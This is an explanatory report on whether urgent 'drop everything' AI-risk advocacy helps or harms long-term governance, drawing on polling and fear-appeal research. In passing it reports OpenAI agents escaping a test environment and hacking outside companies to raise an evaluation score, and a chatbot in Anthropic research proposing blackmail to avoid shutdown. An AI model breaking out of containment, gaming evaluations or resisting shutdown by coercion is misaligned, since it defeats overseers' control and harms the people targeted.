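# Does urgent "drop everything now" advocacy help or harm long-term AI governance?

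## What a short-window appeal is, and how AI advocates came to make them

AI governance covers the laws, institutions and company commitments that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Many people who work on it think AI may soon become capable enough to escape human control. Some also argue that the chance to prevent this will be gone within months, so their colleagues, and sometimes the public, should set other work aside and push now for a law or a halt to AI development. Critics, many of whom are just as worried about AI, reply that these short-window appeals do long-term governance more harm than good because they damage advocates' credibility, wear out the people who answer them and produce hurried policy that does not last.

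One example is *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026), posted in November 2026 on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers publish. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, had just reported that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies. Jurkovic concluded that if the leading company fails to make its systems safe in time, there is a substantial chance that only a pause or "aggressive pacing" within the next 6 to 12 months would avert catastrophe.

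Jurkovic then wrote that people without technical training should either press AI companies to slow down voluntarily or lobby California for a law or an executive order. In Jurkovic's view, lobbying in Washington would make sense only after an incident roughly ten times worse than the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Jurkovic thought most nontechnical people in AI safety were following plans unlikely to succeed in the time left and should probably switch.

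*Timelines* are forecasts of how long it will take to build AI of a given ability, now usually *superintelligence*, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Two people who quote different timelines may be forecasting different events. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists six events that people forecast, from the first system with a particular capability to the death of every human. The important one for an advocate is the point of no return, after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. Mowshowitz expects people to lose the ability to change the outcome gradually, so nobody can date that point, even afterwards.

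A *pause* stops the development of more capable AI for a time, while *pacing* slows it deliberately. Jurkovic would accept either, but others treat the choice as fundamental. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for pacing in an essay published on 30 November 2026. He called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. Lifland (2026) replied the next day for the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. The group wants a pause on AI research and development as soon as possible. It sees this as a first step that would show China that the United States is serious and allow time to negotiate an international slowdown, which it thinks would have to last many years.

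### Four claims inside one appeal

An *urgency framing* makes the need to act very soon the main point of a message about a problem. A *short-window appeal* also calls for intense effort now, on the grounds that the chance to act will close within a short time, stated or implied. Jurkovic's post is a clear example. It combines four claims that can be judged separately: the risk is grave, the risk is near, action must come before a particular date, and people should leave other work to take that action. AI campaigners have often made some of these claims without the others.

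The best-known statement on AI risk addresses only how serious the risk is. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed a single sentence, published in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023): "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories gave no date, proposed no policy and asked nobody to change jobs. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, said it was "not too early" to put guardrails in place, which suggests a danger still some way off.

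The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for many years, says the danger is near but declines to name a date. In *Take Action*, MIRI urges the international community to "act immediately" to build an off-switch, meaning the treaties and physical infrastructure needed to shut down hazardous AI projects. It concedes that experts are largely "flying blind" about where the field is heading, but argues that this uncertainty is a reason for haste, just as an engineer who does not know whether a bridge will hold should keep vehicles off it. MIRI asks little of ordinary readers, mainly that they start conversations about the risk and distrust the reasoning that something must be done, this is something, and therefore this must be done.

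A forecast can give dates without asking readers to act on them. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. The project offered it as a forecast and did not tell readers to quit their jobs. It has kept revising its dates. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate for the arrival of AI that a company would choose to keep over all its human software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

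A *dated deadline* is a claim that action must come before a particular date. To derive one from a forecast of this kind, someone must also estimate how long the remedy takes to arrange and how late it would still work. Those estimates usually get much less scrutiny than the forecast, although the deadline depends on them just as heavily.

PauseAI, a campaign group that wants a global pause, asks people to change their work without naming a date. Its *Take action* advises newcomers to alignment (research on making AI systems do what their makers intend) to consider moving to pause advocacy unless they are extremely skilled, because "there just isn't time to spin up a career in Alignment". It suggests that all other work may amount to rearranging deckchairs on the Titanic. It also recommends being less exacting, publishing quickly, and leaving out caveats unless someone asks for them.

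Jurkovic makes all four claims, but with exceptions. Jurkovic thinks some people should stay in technical alignment work in case superintelligence does arrive soon, and that outside researchers should build the measurements a pause would need. Jurkovic is also addressing only people who already work on AI safety, and asking them to move from one part of it to another. PauseAI's advice to alignment newcomers is similar. Advocates in this field seldom use "drop everything" to mean that people in unrelated jobs, such as nursing, should quit. This limits the harm such appeals can do to the wider public and concentrates any harm on a fairly small community of professionals.

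### From a six-month pause to a six-month window

The present run of appeals began with the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published on 22 March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter, which eventually drew more than 31,000 signatures, called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, though other AI work could continue. The signatories wanted a public, verifiable pause that included every key developer, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange one quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared, externally audited safety protocols strict enough to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

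The letter also contained a longer list of demands for policymakers, which drew less notice. It asked for:

- regulators dedicated to AI
- tracking of highly capable systems and large stocks of computing power
- watermarking, to help people tell real material from synthetic
- auditing and certification
- liability for harm that AI causes
- public money for safety research
- institutions able to cope with economic and political disruption

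No government could build all this in half a year, and the institute knew it. Nine days later, in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), it wrote that the work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months" and that the pause could help to channel political will towards it. It also argued that six months was too short for rival developers to catch up. Six months was therefore the length of the pause, chosen at least partly because it was politically tolerable, and not an estimate of how long humanity had left. It still came to serve as a deadline, and the institute itself marked its expiry in September with *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). By then, no leading lab had announced a pause of the kind the letter requested.

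The extinction statement followed two months after the letter, and the people who signed it included heads of the companies that the letter's signatories had asked to stop. A sentence with no date and no specific request is easier to sign, which probably explains much of the difference between the two lists.

By 2025 the demands had become stricter, but most no longer came with dates. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published that September, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die", as quoted on the LessWrong community's page on *IABIED*. Their claim doesn't depend on whether this happens in 2027 or 2060. A month later a coalition of scientists, faith leaders and public figures called for a ban on developing superintelligence. According to the Future of Life Institute's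 *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the ban would last until there is broad scientific consensus that the work can proceed safely and strong public support, rather than for a fixed period like the six months the institute asked for in 2023.

Events in the summer of 2026 revived the sense of a closing window. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the incident unsettled even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said the industry might have to pace development to give society time to "harden".

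A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, and within the week Willison (2026) reported 1,324, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet; the tools were for use if a slowdown ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) fairly labelled the letter "Build the brake", since it calls for urgent preparation but leaves open when anyone should use the tools.

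On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, publicly resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" (quoted in Osterhout, *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity*, 2026). Coxon also wrote, in a thread quoted in The Ringer's *The AI Apocalypse Bracket* (2026), that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) counts at least four earlier resignations or mass statements of the same kind since 2023, none of which reached nearly as many people.

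Eight days after the resignation, Yudkowsky and Soares marked their book's first anniversary. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recalled that the book had become an instant bestseller, that its admirers ranged from Whoopi Goldberg to Steve Bannon, and that Representative Brad Sherman had held it up in Congress in January. After describing the summer's break-ins, they wrote that "we need all hands on deck", which was their reason for giving away 1,000 electronic copies of the book and inviting readers to send one to a friend. Urgent language can accompany a small request, and a critic who quotes only the language will misread it as a call to drop everything.

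The METR report of early November then prompted appeals whose language did match their request. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, predicted that AI systems might be able to take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause until alignment and security were in much better shape, as Mowshowitz recounts. Jurkovic published in the same fortnight. Both were estimating how much time remained before stopping would be too late, whereas the six months in the 2023 letter was how long its signatories wanted development to stop.

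Jurkovic's posts show how such a window can shrink without the forecast moving much. *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, from December 2024, gave a median of three years until AGI, or roughly the end of 2027. In November 2026 Jurkovic added a note that the median was "back to roughly" where it had started, around the end of 2027, so it had evidently moved later in between. A reader who saw only the two titles might think the predicted date had moved two years earlier, when most of the change came from time passing.

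### The positions, and what would count as help or harm

People who think urgent action is warranted now, such as Christiano, Jurkovic and the AI Futures Project, argue that a slow campaign for good institutions is worthless if superintelligence arrives before those institutions exist. Some of them add that *policy windows*, when a problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide and a law can pass, are brief, and that advocates who wait for certainty will miss them.

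A second group, to which Mowshowitz partly belongs, accepts the risk but objects to staking so much on a date. He considers superintelligence in 2027 a realistic possibility and thinks any plan that needs more time is bad. But he thinks a plan with no fallback for slower progress is equally bad, and he worries that some people now treat 2027 as the baseline. MIRI's advice that a large coalition will probably achieve more than a small, passionate one also fits this view, although few organisations describe the danger in starker terms.

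Others think the alarm itself is mistaken. Some who replied to Coxon dismissed the resignation as a marketing ploy, and the political scientist Ian Bremmer wondered how anyone could reach such a definite conclusion "after six weeks on the job". Doubt has also come from within the community that worries about AI. *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a LessWrong post from June 2025, proposed that people should seriously reconsider their focus on doom if the world looks much the same in 2028. One commenter preferred to wait until 2032 or 2034, because they expected growth in computing power to have slowed by then.

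This report judges whether an appeal helps or harms by its effects on five things: attention, belief, trust, staying power and durable policy. Attention is whether more people notice the problem, and for how long. Belief is whether listeners come away thinking that the risk is real and that someone can do something about it. Trust is whether those listeners will believe the same advocates next time, especially after a stated date has passed. Staying power is whether the advocates are still at work in five years or have left through *burnout*, the lasting exhaustion, cynicism and loss of a sense of effectiveness that lead people to withdraw. A *durable policy* is a law or institution that stays in force and keeps working after attention and governments have changed.

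An appeal can do well on one of these and badly on another, and how much each should count depends on when one expects superintelligence. Suppose California passed a strict pacing law in 2027 and repealed it in 2029. On Jurkovic's forecast, the law would have been in force during the only years that mattered. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2045 would think the law had protected against a danger that had not yet arrived, and would want to know how much trust the campaign had used up to get those two years.

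## How a warning catches attention, and how long attention lasts

Jacob Coxon's resignation post drew more than 100 million views within days, far more than any similar earlier warning. If urgent appeals are meant partly to win attention, it matters why only some of them spread and how much of that attention remains a few months later.

The best-known account of how public interest in a problem rises and falls is more than fifty years old. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, described an *issue-attention cycle* with five stages:

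1. In the pre-problem stage, a bad condition exists and some experts or interest groups worry about it, but most people have not noticed.
2. A dramatic event, or a run of them, brings alarmed discovery. A burst of optimism comes with it, because the public at first assumes that society can fix the problem quickly and without much upheaval.
3. People come to see what a real solution would cost, both in money and in giving up arrangements that benefit many of them.
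4. Interest declines. Some people get discouraged, some feel threatened by the remedy and others are simply bored. By then a newer problem is usually going through its own discovery.
5. In the post-problem stage the issue gets little attention, apart from occasional revivals. But the agencies, programmes and laws that governments created at the height of interest often survive.

Both sides of the dispute over urgency can use this. If attention fades but institutions last, advocates should hurry to build them while people are still watching. But the public is most enthusiastic when it knows least about what a solution would require, so support that a campaign wins at the peak may not last through the third stage.

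Downs thought a problem was most likely to go through the cycle when it hurts only a minority, when the arrangements behind it benefit a majority or a powerful few, and when it is not exciting enough to hold an audience by itself. The danger of losing control of AI easily meets the first two conditions. It has hurt very few people so far, and the people who use the technology mostly like it. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes an October 2025 YouGov survey for Yahoo News in which 85% of chatbot users found chatbots at least somewhat helpful.

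In Downs's account, interest fades partly because the audience tires of hearing about the same problem. This also fits AI less well, because companies release more capable systems every few months, and any of these can cause a new incident that renews the alarm. The cycle doesn't specify when each stage happens or how to tell that one has ended, so a determined reader can fit it to almost any rise and fall in interest.

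### How a belief gains strength by repetition

Downs's stages don't explain how alarm spreads from the first few worried people to everyone else. Kuran and Sunstein (1999) proposed a mechanism in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*. People judge how likely an event is by how easily they can think of an example, a mental shortcut called the availability heuristic. In an *availability cascade*, talk about a danger makes it easier to call to mind, so it seems more likely, so people talk about it more.

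Two motives keep the process going. People who know little about a subject treat what others seem to believe as evidence, which produces an informational cascade. They also say what will win approval and keep quiet about doubts that might hurt their reputation, which produces a reputational cascade.

Suppose a researcher resigns and warns that AI may kill everyone. A reader who cannot assess the argument sees that thousands of people seem to accept it, decides it is probably at least partly right and shares the post. The next reader sees slightly more apparent support. A sceptical journalist holds back their doubts that week to avoid sounding complacent. After a few days, the idea of extinction by AI comes to mind easily, and more people appear to believe in it than actually do.

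A claim that spreads this way may still be true. Kuran and Sunstein point out that someone with little information is rational to join an informational cascade. Their main examples are scares they think led to bad regulation, such as the one over Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples. But they also find cascades in the struggle for black civil rights and in campaigns against smoking, and they say such campaigns often do good by forcing discussion of a neglected problem.

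Lichtenberg rightly concludes that the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence that this warning was more credible than earlier ones. By the same reasoning, a critic who calls the September alarm a cascade has explained how people came to believe it but still has to show that it is wrong.

Cascades can also stay inside a small group, such as activists with a shared political aim. Appeals like Jurkovic's circulate in such a group, where many people read the same few forecasters. If ten colleagues all expect superintelligence in 2027, it is hard to tell from inside the group whether they reached that view independently or are repeating a single judgement.

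Kuran and Sunstein call people who try to start cascades "availability entrepreneurs", whatever their cause. AI safety had many of them before September 2026. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, the Future of Life Institute had funded 30 projects to make AI safety content and planned to spend $100,000 a month. All the videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British nonprofit, got just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration got 1.6 million. Campaigners could evidently buy an audience of a million or two, but Coxon's audience was more than fifty times larger.

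### Three resignations

Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril". According to Lichtenberg, Leike's post drew 6.1 million views, and Sharma's drew about 1 million in its first 48 hours. The day after Coxon's post appeared, Hopkins (2026) reported in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* that it had 104 million views. A view means only that the post appeared on somebody's screen. The totals also cover different lengths of time, but adjusting for that would not close the gap.

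Seniority can't explain the difference, since Coxon was a 27-year-old researcher and Leike had been one of the leaders of OpenAI's safety work. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026), an AI researcher who thinks complete extinction too improbable to be worth discussing, attributes most of the difference to timing. Lambert compares the public to damp ground on which years of warnings had failed to catch fire. That changed in the summer of 2026, when the break-in at Hugging Face and then OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, led people outside the industry to begin to think that AI might concern them.

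Lichtenberg also points to the backlash against data centres, the large buildings of computers that run AI. Public opinion shifted from an even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March 2026, so Sharma resigned just as the change was beginning. By September, polls by Gallup and The Economist/YouGov had both found at least 71% opposed to a data centre in their area, and 77% in a Reuters/Ipsos survey were worried about rising electricity rates. Local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects in the first quarter.

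People can be angry about their electricity bills without believing that AI will kill everyone. The backlash more plausibly helped Coxon by creating an audience that already disliked the companies. In late September, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

These conditions help to explain why a warning was more likely to catch attention in 2026 than in 2024, but not why Coxon's was the one that spread. If a receptive public had been enough, the "Pacing the Frontier" letter should have caused the uproar. It came out in late July, when the break-in was fresh news and opinion had already turned against data centres, and some of its signatories were far better known than Coxon.

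Coxon also had support from people who still worked at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, publicly backed the warning and said he personally put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Two other Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also endorsed Coxon's account, which Benton called "broadly accurate". Endorsements like these can start or strengthen an informational cascade. Most readers could not check what Coxon said about superintelligence, but they could see that colleagues with strong reasons to deny it agreed. The attention may also have prompted some of the endorsements, because colleagues have more reason to comment on a post that is already spreading.

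Press coverage also helped the story spread. Coxon had arranged an exclusive with The Wall Street Journal before posting, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day. Lambert suspects that advocacy groups knew in advance and were ready to amplify the post. Some people concluded that the episode was staged, but Lambert thinks that nobody involved, including Coxon, expected the post to spread so widely.

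Luck probably mattered a good deal too. Whether a cascade happens can depend on small things, such as which large account shares a post first or how a platform's algorithm ranks it in the first hour. The best reading of the episode is that the summer's events and the anger over data centres made a very large cascade possible, while the endorsements and the newspaper exclusive gave this post a better chance than the July letter had. Nobody knows how much was chance, so an advocate who copied everything Coxon did might get only a million views.

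The messages differed more than they first appear to, so their different results don't show that wording hardly matters. Leike complained about priorities inside one company, while Sharma spoke of peril in general terms. Coxon accused two companies by name of risking everyone's lives, perhaps within the decade, and the July letter asked for tools.

Coxon's message was the bluntest of the four and came closest to giving a date. It also had the best timing and the most visible support, and with so few cases, nobody can separate the effects of these advantages.

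One anecdote in the Inquirer's article does suggest that a single word can matter a great deal. Drew Spartz, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, posted one about Anthropic research in which a chatbot proposed blackmail to avoid being shut down. After the video flopped, he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views.

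This is a cleaner comparison than the resignations because the video was the same. Still, it is one creator's account of one success, and the algorithm might have promoted the video anyway. It also shows only that people clicked. Measuring how alarming language affects listeners' beliefs requires controlled experiments that change only the words.

### After the 2023 peak

View counts cover one platform for a few days. Polls that repeat the same question are a better guide to what lasted, and a usable series exists for the 2023 peak. YouGov polled 20,810 American adults on 3 April 2023, twelve days after the Future of Life Institute's letter, for *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI*. It found 19% very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. In November, the figures were 18% and 25%. A year later, in a survey of 1,110 adults reported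 in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, 36% were very or somewhat concerned about the same possibility.

Total concern therefore fell from 46% to 43% in under eight months, and to 36% after about twenty. The first drop is small enough that sampling error could account for much of it, but the second is probably real. Concern faded much more slowly than Downs's picture of a bored public would suggest. Measuring how much of the original 46% was due to the letter would require a survey from before March 2023.

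People can also say they are very concerned about an outcome they think unlikely, simply because it would be so terrible. When YouGov asked Americans how likely several possible causes of extinction were, 44% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. That put AI near the bottom of the list, below nuclear weapons (70%) and an act of God (62%).

### After September 2026

The 2026 peak is harder to measure. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* warns that comparable long-run polling on AI is rare, and the polls on extinction are hard to compare because they asked different questions. In the Yahoo News survey of October 2025, 53% of adults thought AI somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. In The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), a poll of 3,008 registered voters that ended on 3 June, 27% thought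 it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct. In the Quinnipiac poll in late September, 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

Differences in wording must explain much of why fear appears to halve in eight months and then nearly triple over the summer. It is easier to be "somewhat concerned" about something that "could" threaten survival than to call extinction likely. Campaigners would be misusing the June and September figures if they quoted them side by side as proof that Coxon changed the public's mind.

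Answers to questions that pollsters have asked more than once have changed less. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported that 71% said AI was developing "too fast" in May. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reported 64% from an AP-NORC poll taken between 24 and 28 September. These two polls show no sign of a jump in concern, but their designs differed, so the lower September figure does not show that people had calmed down.

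Fears about AI's effect on jobs were growing before Coxon resigned. The share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, half a year before the resignation (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026).

There is some evidence that concern rose in September itself. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) drew on polling from 18 to 21 September, and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* described a similar trend in Britain after the same warnings. Concern probably did go up, but it was already rising, and the increase was much smaller than one would expect from the view counts.

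The clearest long-term change is that concern about AI ending humanity has grown among liberals but not conservatives. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, from September 2026, reported 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives.

Because of the three-year gap, we can't attribute the partisan divide to Coxon or to urgent advocacy in particular. The divide still makes a law harder to preserve through a change of government, since a party can more easily undo a law associated with its opponents. But in the AP-NORC poll, 54% of Republicans also thought AI was developing too quickly, and Democrats and Republicans were about equally keen for the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control.

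### Worried, but voting on something else

Voters can believe that AI may end humanity and still vote on other issues. In The Argument's June poll, only 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't rank AI that high. Existential risk also ranked lowest among the public's possible concerns about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships, according to the Inquirer's April description of research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety.

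September's alarm did not make AI voters' top concern. Seven weeks after Coxon's post, Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, reported from Gallup polling that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran were voters' top priorities. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) cited an AP-NORC survey that put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI. These polls used different formats from The Argument's, so AI may have risen somewhat from its 6% there. Even if it did, AI was still far from deciding an election eight weeks after the largest AI alarm so far.

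Most worried people did not want the most drastic remedy either. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of AI development, 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% chose slowing down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reported in mid-September that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported independent safety standards, even if the standards slowed development. Advocates of slowing AI development therefore have more public support than advocates of a pause, and ordinary regulation has more support than either.

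The Argument's analysts think AI ranks so low because the danger remains theoretical to most voters. Lakshya Jain, who runs the magazine's polling, compares AI with abortion. Overturning Roe v. Wade, the ruling that protected abortion rights, was unpopular even before the Supreme Court did it in 2022, but until then polls gave little hint of how much it would hurt Republicans. Jain's colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that AI, too, will matter to voters only after a crisis.

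If they are right, warnings like Coxon's may still help by leaving behind a worry that people act on only after something goes wrong. Advocates who expect a serious but survivable accident first can hope that the public will then be ready to respond. But those who think the first real disaster might be impossible to recover from need people to act before it happens, and a burst of attention in September 2026 did not make most people treat AI as a priority.

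## What fear, deadlines and emergency language do to listeners

Controlled experiments can show whether a message frightened listeners, persuaded them or made them willing to act, which a view count can't. They measure belief, trust, intention and action. Intention is what listeners say they would do or support, and action is the time, money or effort they actually give. People who argue about urgency often confuse these two. One message can raise some of the four measures and lower others.

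### Threat first, then efficacy

A *fear appeal* is a message that tries to change behaviour by describing a threat to the listener. Much of the research on fear appeals uses the *extended parallel process model*, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992. In this model, listeners first judge how serious the threat is and whether it could happen to them. If they think it is trivial or remote, they stop there. Otherwise they go on to judge *efficacy*, which is whether the recommended action would work and whether they are able to take it.

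Frightened listeners who answer yes to both parts of the second judgement take the action to deal with the danger. Those who answer no try to manage their fear instead, by denying the threat, avoiding the subject or resisting the message. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy in Interactive Digital Narrative*, a trial of messages about heavy drinking, calls the first response danger control and the second fear control.

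Suppose two campaigners email the same people in California, both warning that AI could escape human control within a year. The first adds that a state legislative committee will vote on a safety bill on Thursday, that the local member is undecided and that calling the member's office takes two minutes. The second adds that only a worldwide halt would be enough and that no government is working on one. The first email gives readers a way to act on the danger, while the second leaves them only with ways to ease their fear, and the easiest are to stop reading, decide that the danger is exaggerated or dismiss the sender as a crank.

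The first email is weaker than it looks because, although anyone can make the call, a sensible reader may doubt that a Californian law would restrain developers in other countries. A phone call about AI helps only if many other people call, the bill passes and the law works, whereas a vaccine gives the person who takes it some protection even if nobody else does. Researchers have tested Witte's model mostly on health advice, where it is much easier to believe that the action will bring about the result.

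A short window can make matters worse because it makes listeners feel more threatened and less confident that they can prevent the disaster. If disaster is six months away, the danger feels closer, but an international treaty also looks less achievable. Setting a date for action is different from setting one for the disaster, because Thursday's vote makes the first campaigner's request more concrete without implying that it will be too late by Friday.

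### Fear usually persuades, a little

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) is the most thorough test of these ideas. This meta-analysis, a study that combines earlier results, pooled 248 samples totalling 27,372 participants. Each experiment compared people given a more frightening message with people given a milder one or none, then measured their attitudes, intentions or behaviour.

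The average effect was 0.29 standard deviations in the direction the message recommended. In other words, a typical person in the more frightened group would score higher than about 61% of the comparison group. That is a modest effect, but it is clearly positive. The researchers also checked which features of a message went with larger or smaller effects:

| Comparison | Average effect (standard deviations) | 95% confidence interval | Samples |
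| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Message included a statement about efficacy | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 | 92 |
| Message had no such statement | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 | 154 |
| Message recommended a one-time action | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 | 82 |
| Message recommended a repeated action | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 | 166 |
| High fear compared with moderate fear | −0.05 | −0.34 to 0.24 | 21 |

These results support a weak version of the efficacy theory and contradict a strong one. Messages with an efficacy statement had about twice the effect of messages without one, but both worked. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no category of message, action or audience in which fear appeals reliably backfired. These experiments suggest that frightening people without offering a solution does not usually make them disengage, as some critics warn it will.

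The last row shows no detectable benefit from making a moderately frightening message more frightening. The estimate comes from only 21 samples, and its wide interval is compatible with a moderate effect in either direction. Still, it gives campaigners no reason to expect "everyone will die" to persuade more people than "this could be catastrophic".

Because of the difference between one-time and repeated actions, the evidence supports short-window appeals for a phone call better than those asking people to change careers. But the repeated actions studied were things like regular exercise, so applying this result to careers takes some extrapolation.

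There are other reasons to be careful with these results. At least 202 of the 248 samples concerned health, and only 13 concerned the environment or society. More than half of the samples consisted of university students. Most of the comparisons in the table are between different studies, which may have differed in other ways. Results also vary widely between individual experiments. In a 2009 experiment by Wong and Cappella, a fear appeal had no effect on intentions when efficacy was low and a large effect (0.81) when it was high. In a smaller experiment by Wurtele and Maddux, the effect was 1.42 with no efficacy message and slightly negative with a message that only assured people they could take the recommended action.

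*Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a decades-old dispute over whether fear appeals work. Opponents argue that they provoke defensive reactions and are effective only in rare cases. Part of the disagreement may come from what researchers measure. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear changed attitudes more than intentions. Only one of the 54 measured what people did, and it found that adding a fear appeal to information about tetanus made no difference to how many people got vaccinated.

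### Gloom, sharing and trees

Climate change is a closer comparison for AI than vaccination, because no individual can fix it and campaigners have argued about gloomy messaging for years. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 59,440 participants in 63 countries. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of 11 short interventions or to a control group that read a passage from *Great Expectations*. One intervention was a deliberately gloomy account of the consequences of climate change, with pictures, in the style many campaigners use.

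The researchers then measured four outcomes: belief in climate change, support for climate policies, willingness to share a post about eating less meat and dairy, and effort on a tedious task. In the task, participants searched pages of 60 numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. For every page someone completed, up to eight, the researchers paid for a real tree.

The gloomy message raised willingness to share the post by 12.1%, the largest gain from any intervention. By comparison, the best intervention for belief in climate change raised it by 2.3%, and the best for policy support raised it by 2.6%. But people who read the gloomy message planted fewer trees than the control group. The message also reduced support for climate policies among people whose initial belief in climate change was low to moderate, up to about 65 on a scale from 0 to 100.

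Both doubters and believers became more willing to share after reading the gloomy message. This should make advocates cautious about interpreting figures like Coxon's 104 million views. If people respond to AI warnings as they do to climate warnings, some people who share an alarming post don't believe it, and some believers won't do anything harder than share it.

The interventions that lowered tree planting also took the longest, so people who had already spent several minutes on a survey may have just wanted to finish. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, five interventions increased tree planting, though the gloomy message was not one of them. Some others still reduced it. The researchers suggest that vivid descriptions of the consequences might make planting a few trees seem futile, which Witte's model would predict, but they didn't test that explanation directly.

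In every group, the people willing to share a post also planted more trees. This counts against another possible explanation, that people who had agreed to share felt they had already done their part.

The backfire on policy support may matter more for AI, because AI campaigners want laws more than individual effort. Far more people accept that climate change is real than think AI is likely to cause extinction. Average belief in the climate experiment was 86 out of 100, while 27% of American voters in The Argument's June poll thought extinction likely. The AI audience therefore probably contains many more people in the range of belief where gloom lowered support for climate policy. Whether they would react the same way is unknown. Climate policy has been a partisan fight for decades, so some doubters in 2022 and 2023 may have associated the gloomy message with their political opponents.

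An intervention closer to Witte's idea of efficacy did better on policy. Reading about successful campaigns, including the one to restore the ozone layer, raised policy support among people with middling to high belief in climate change. But giving people a personal task isn't always enough. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, a later tournament of the same kind, tested a method that major environmental agencies promote widely, giving participants feedback about their own carbon footprints. The feedback didn't change their behaviour.

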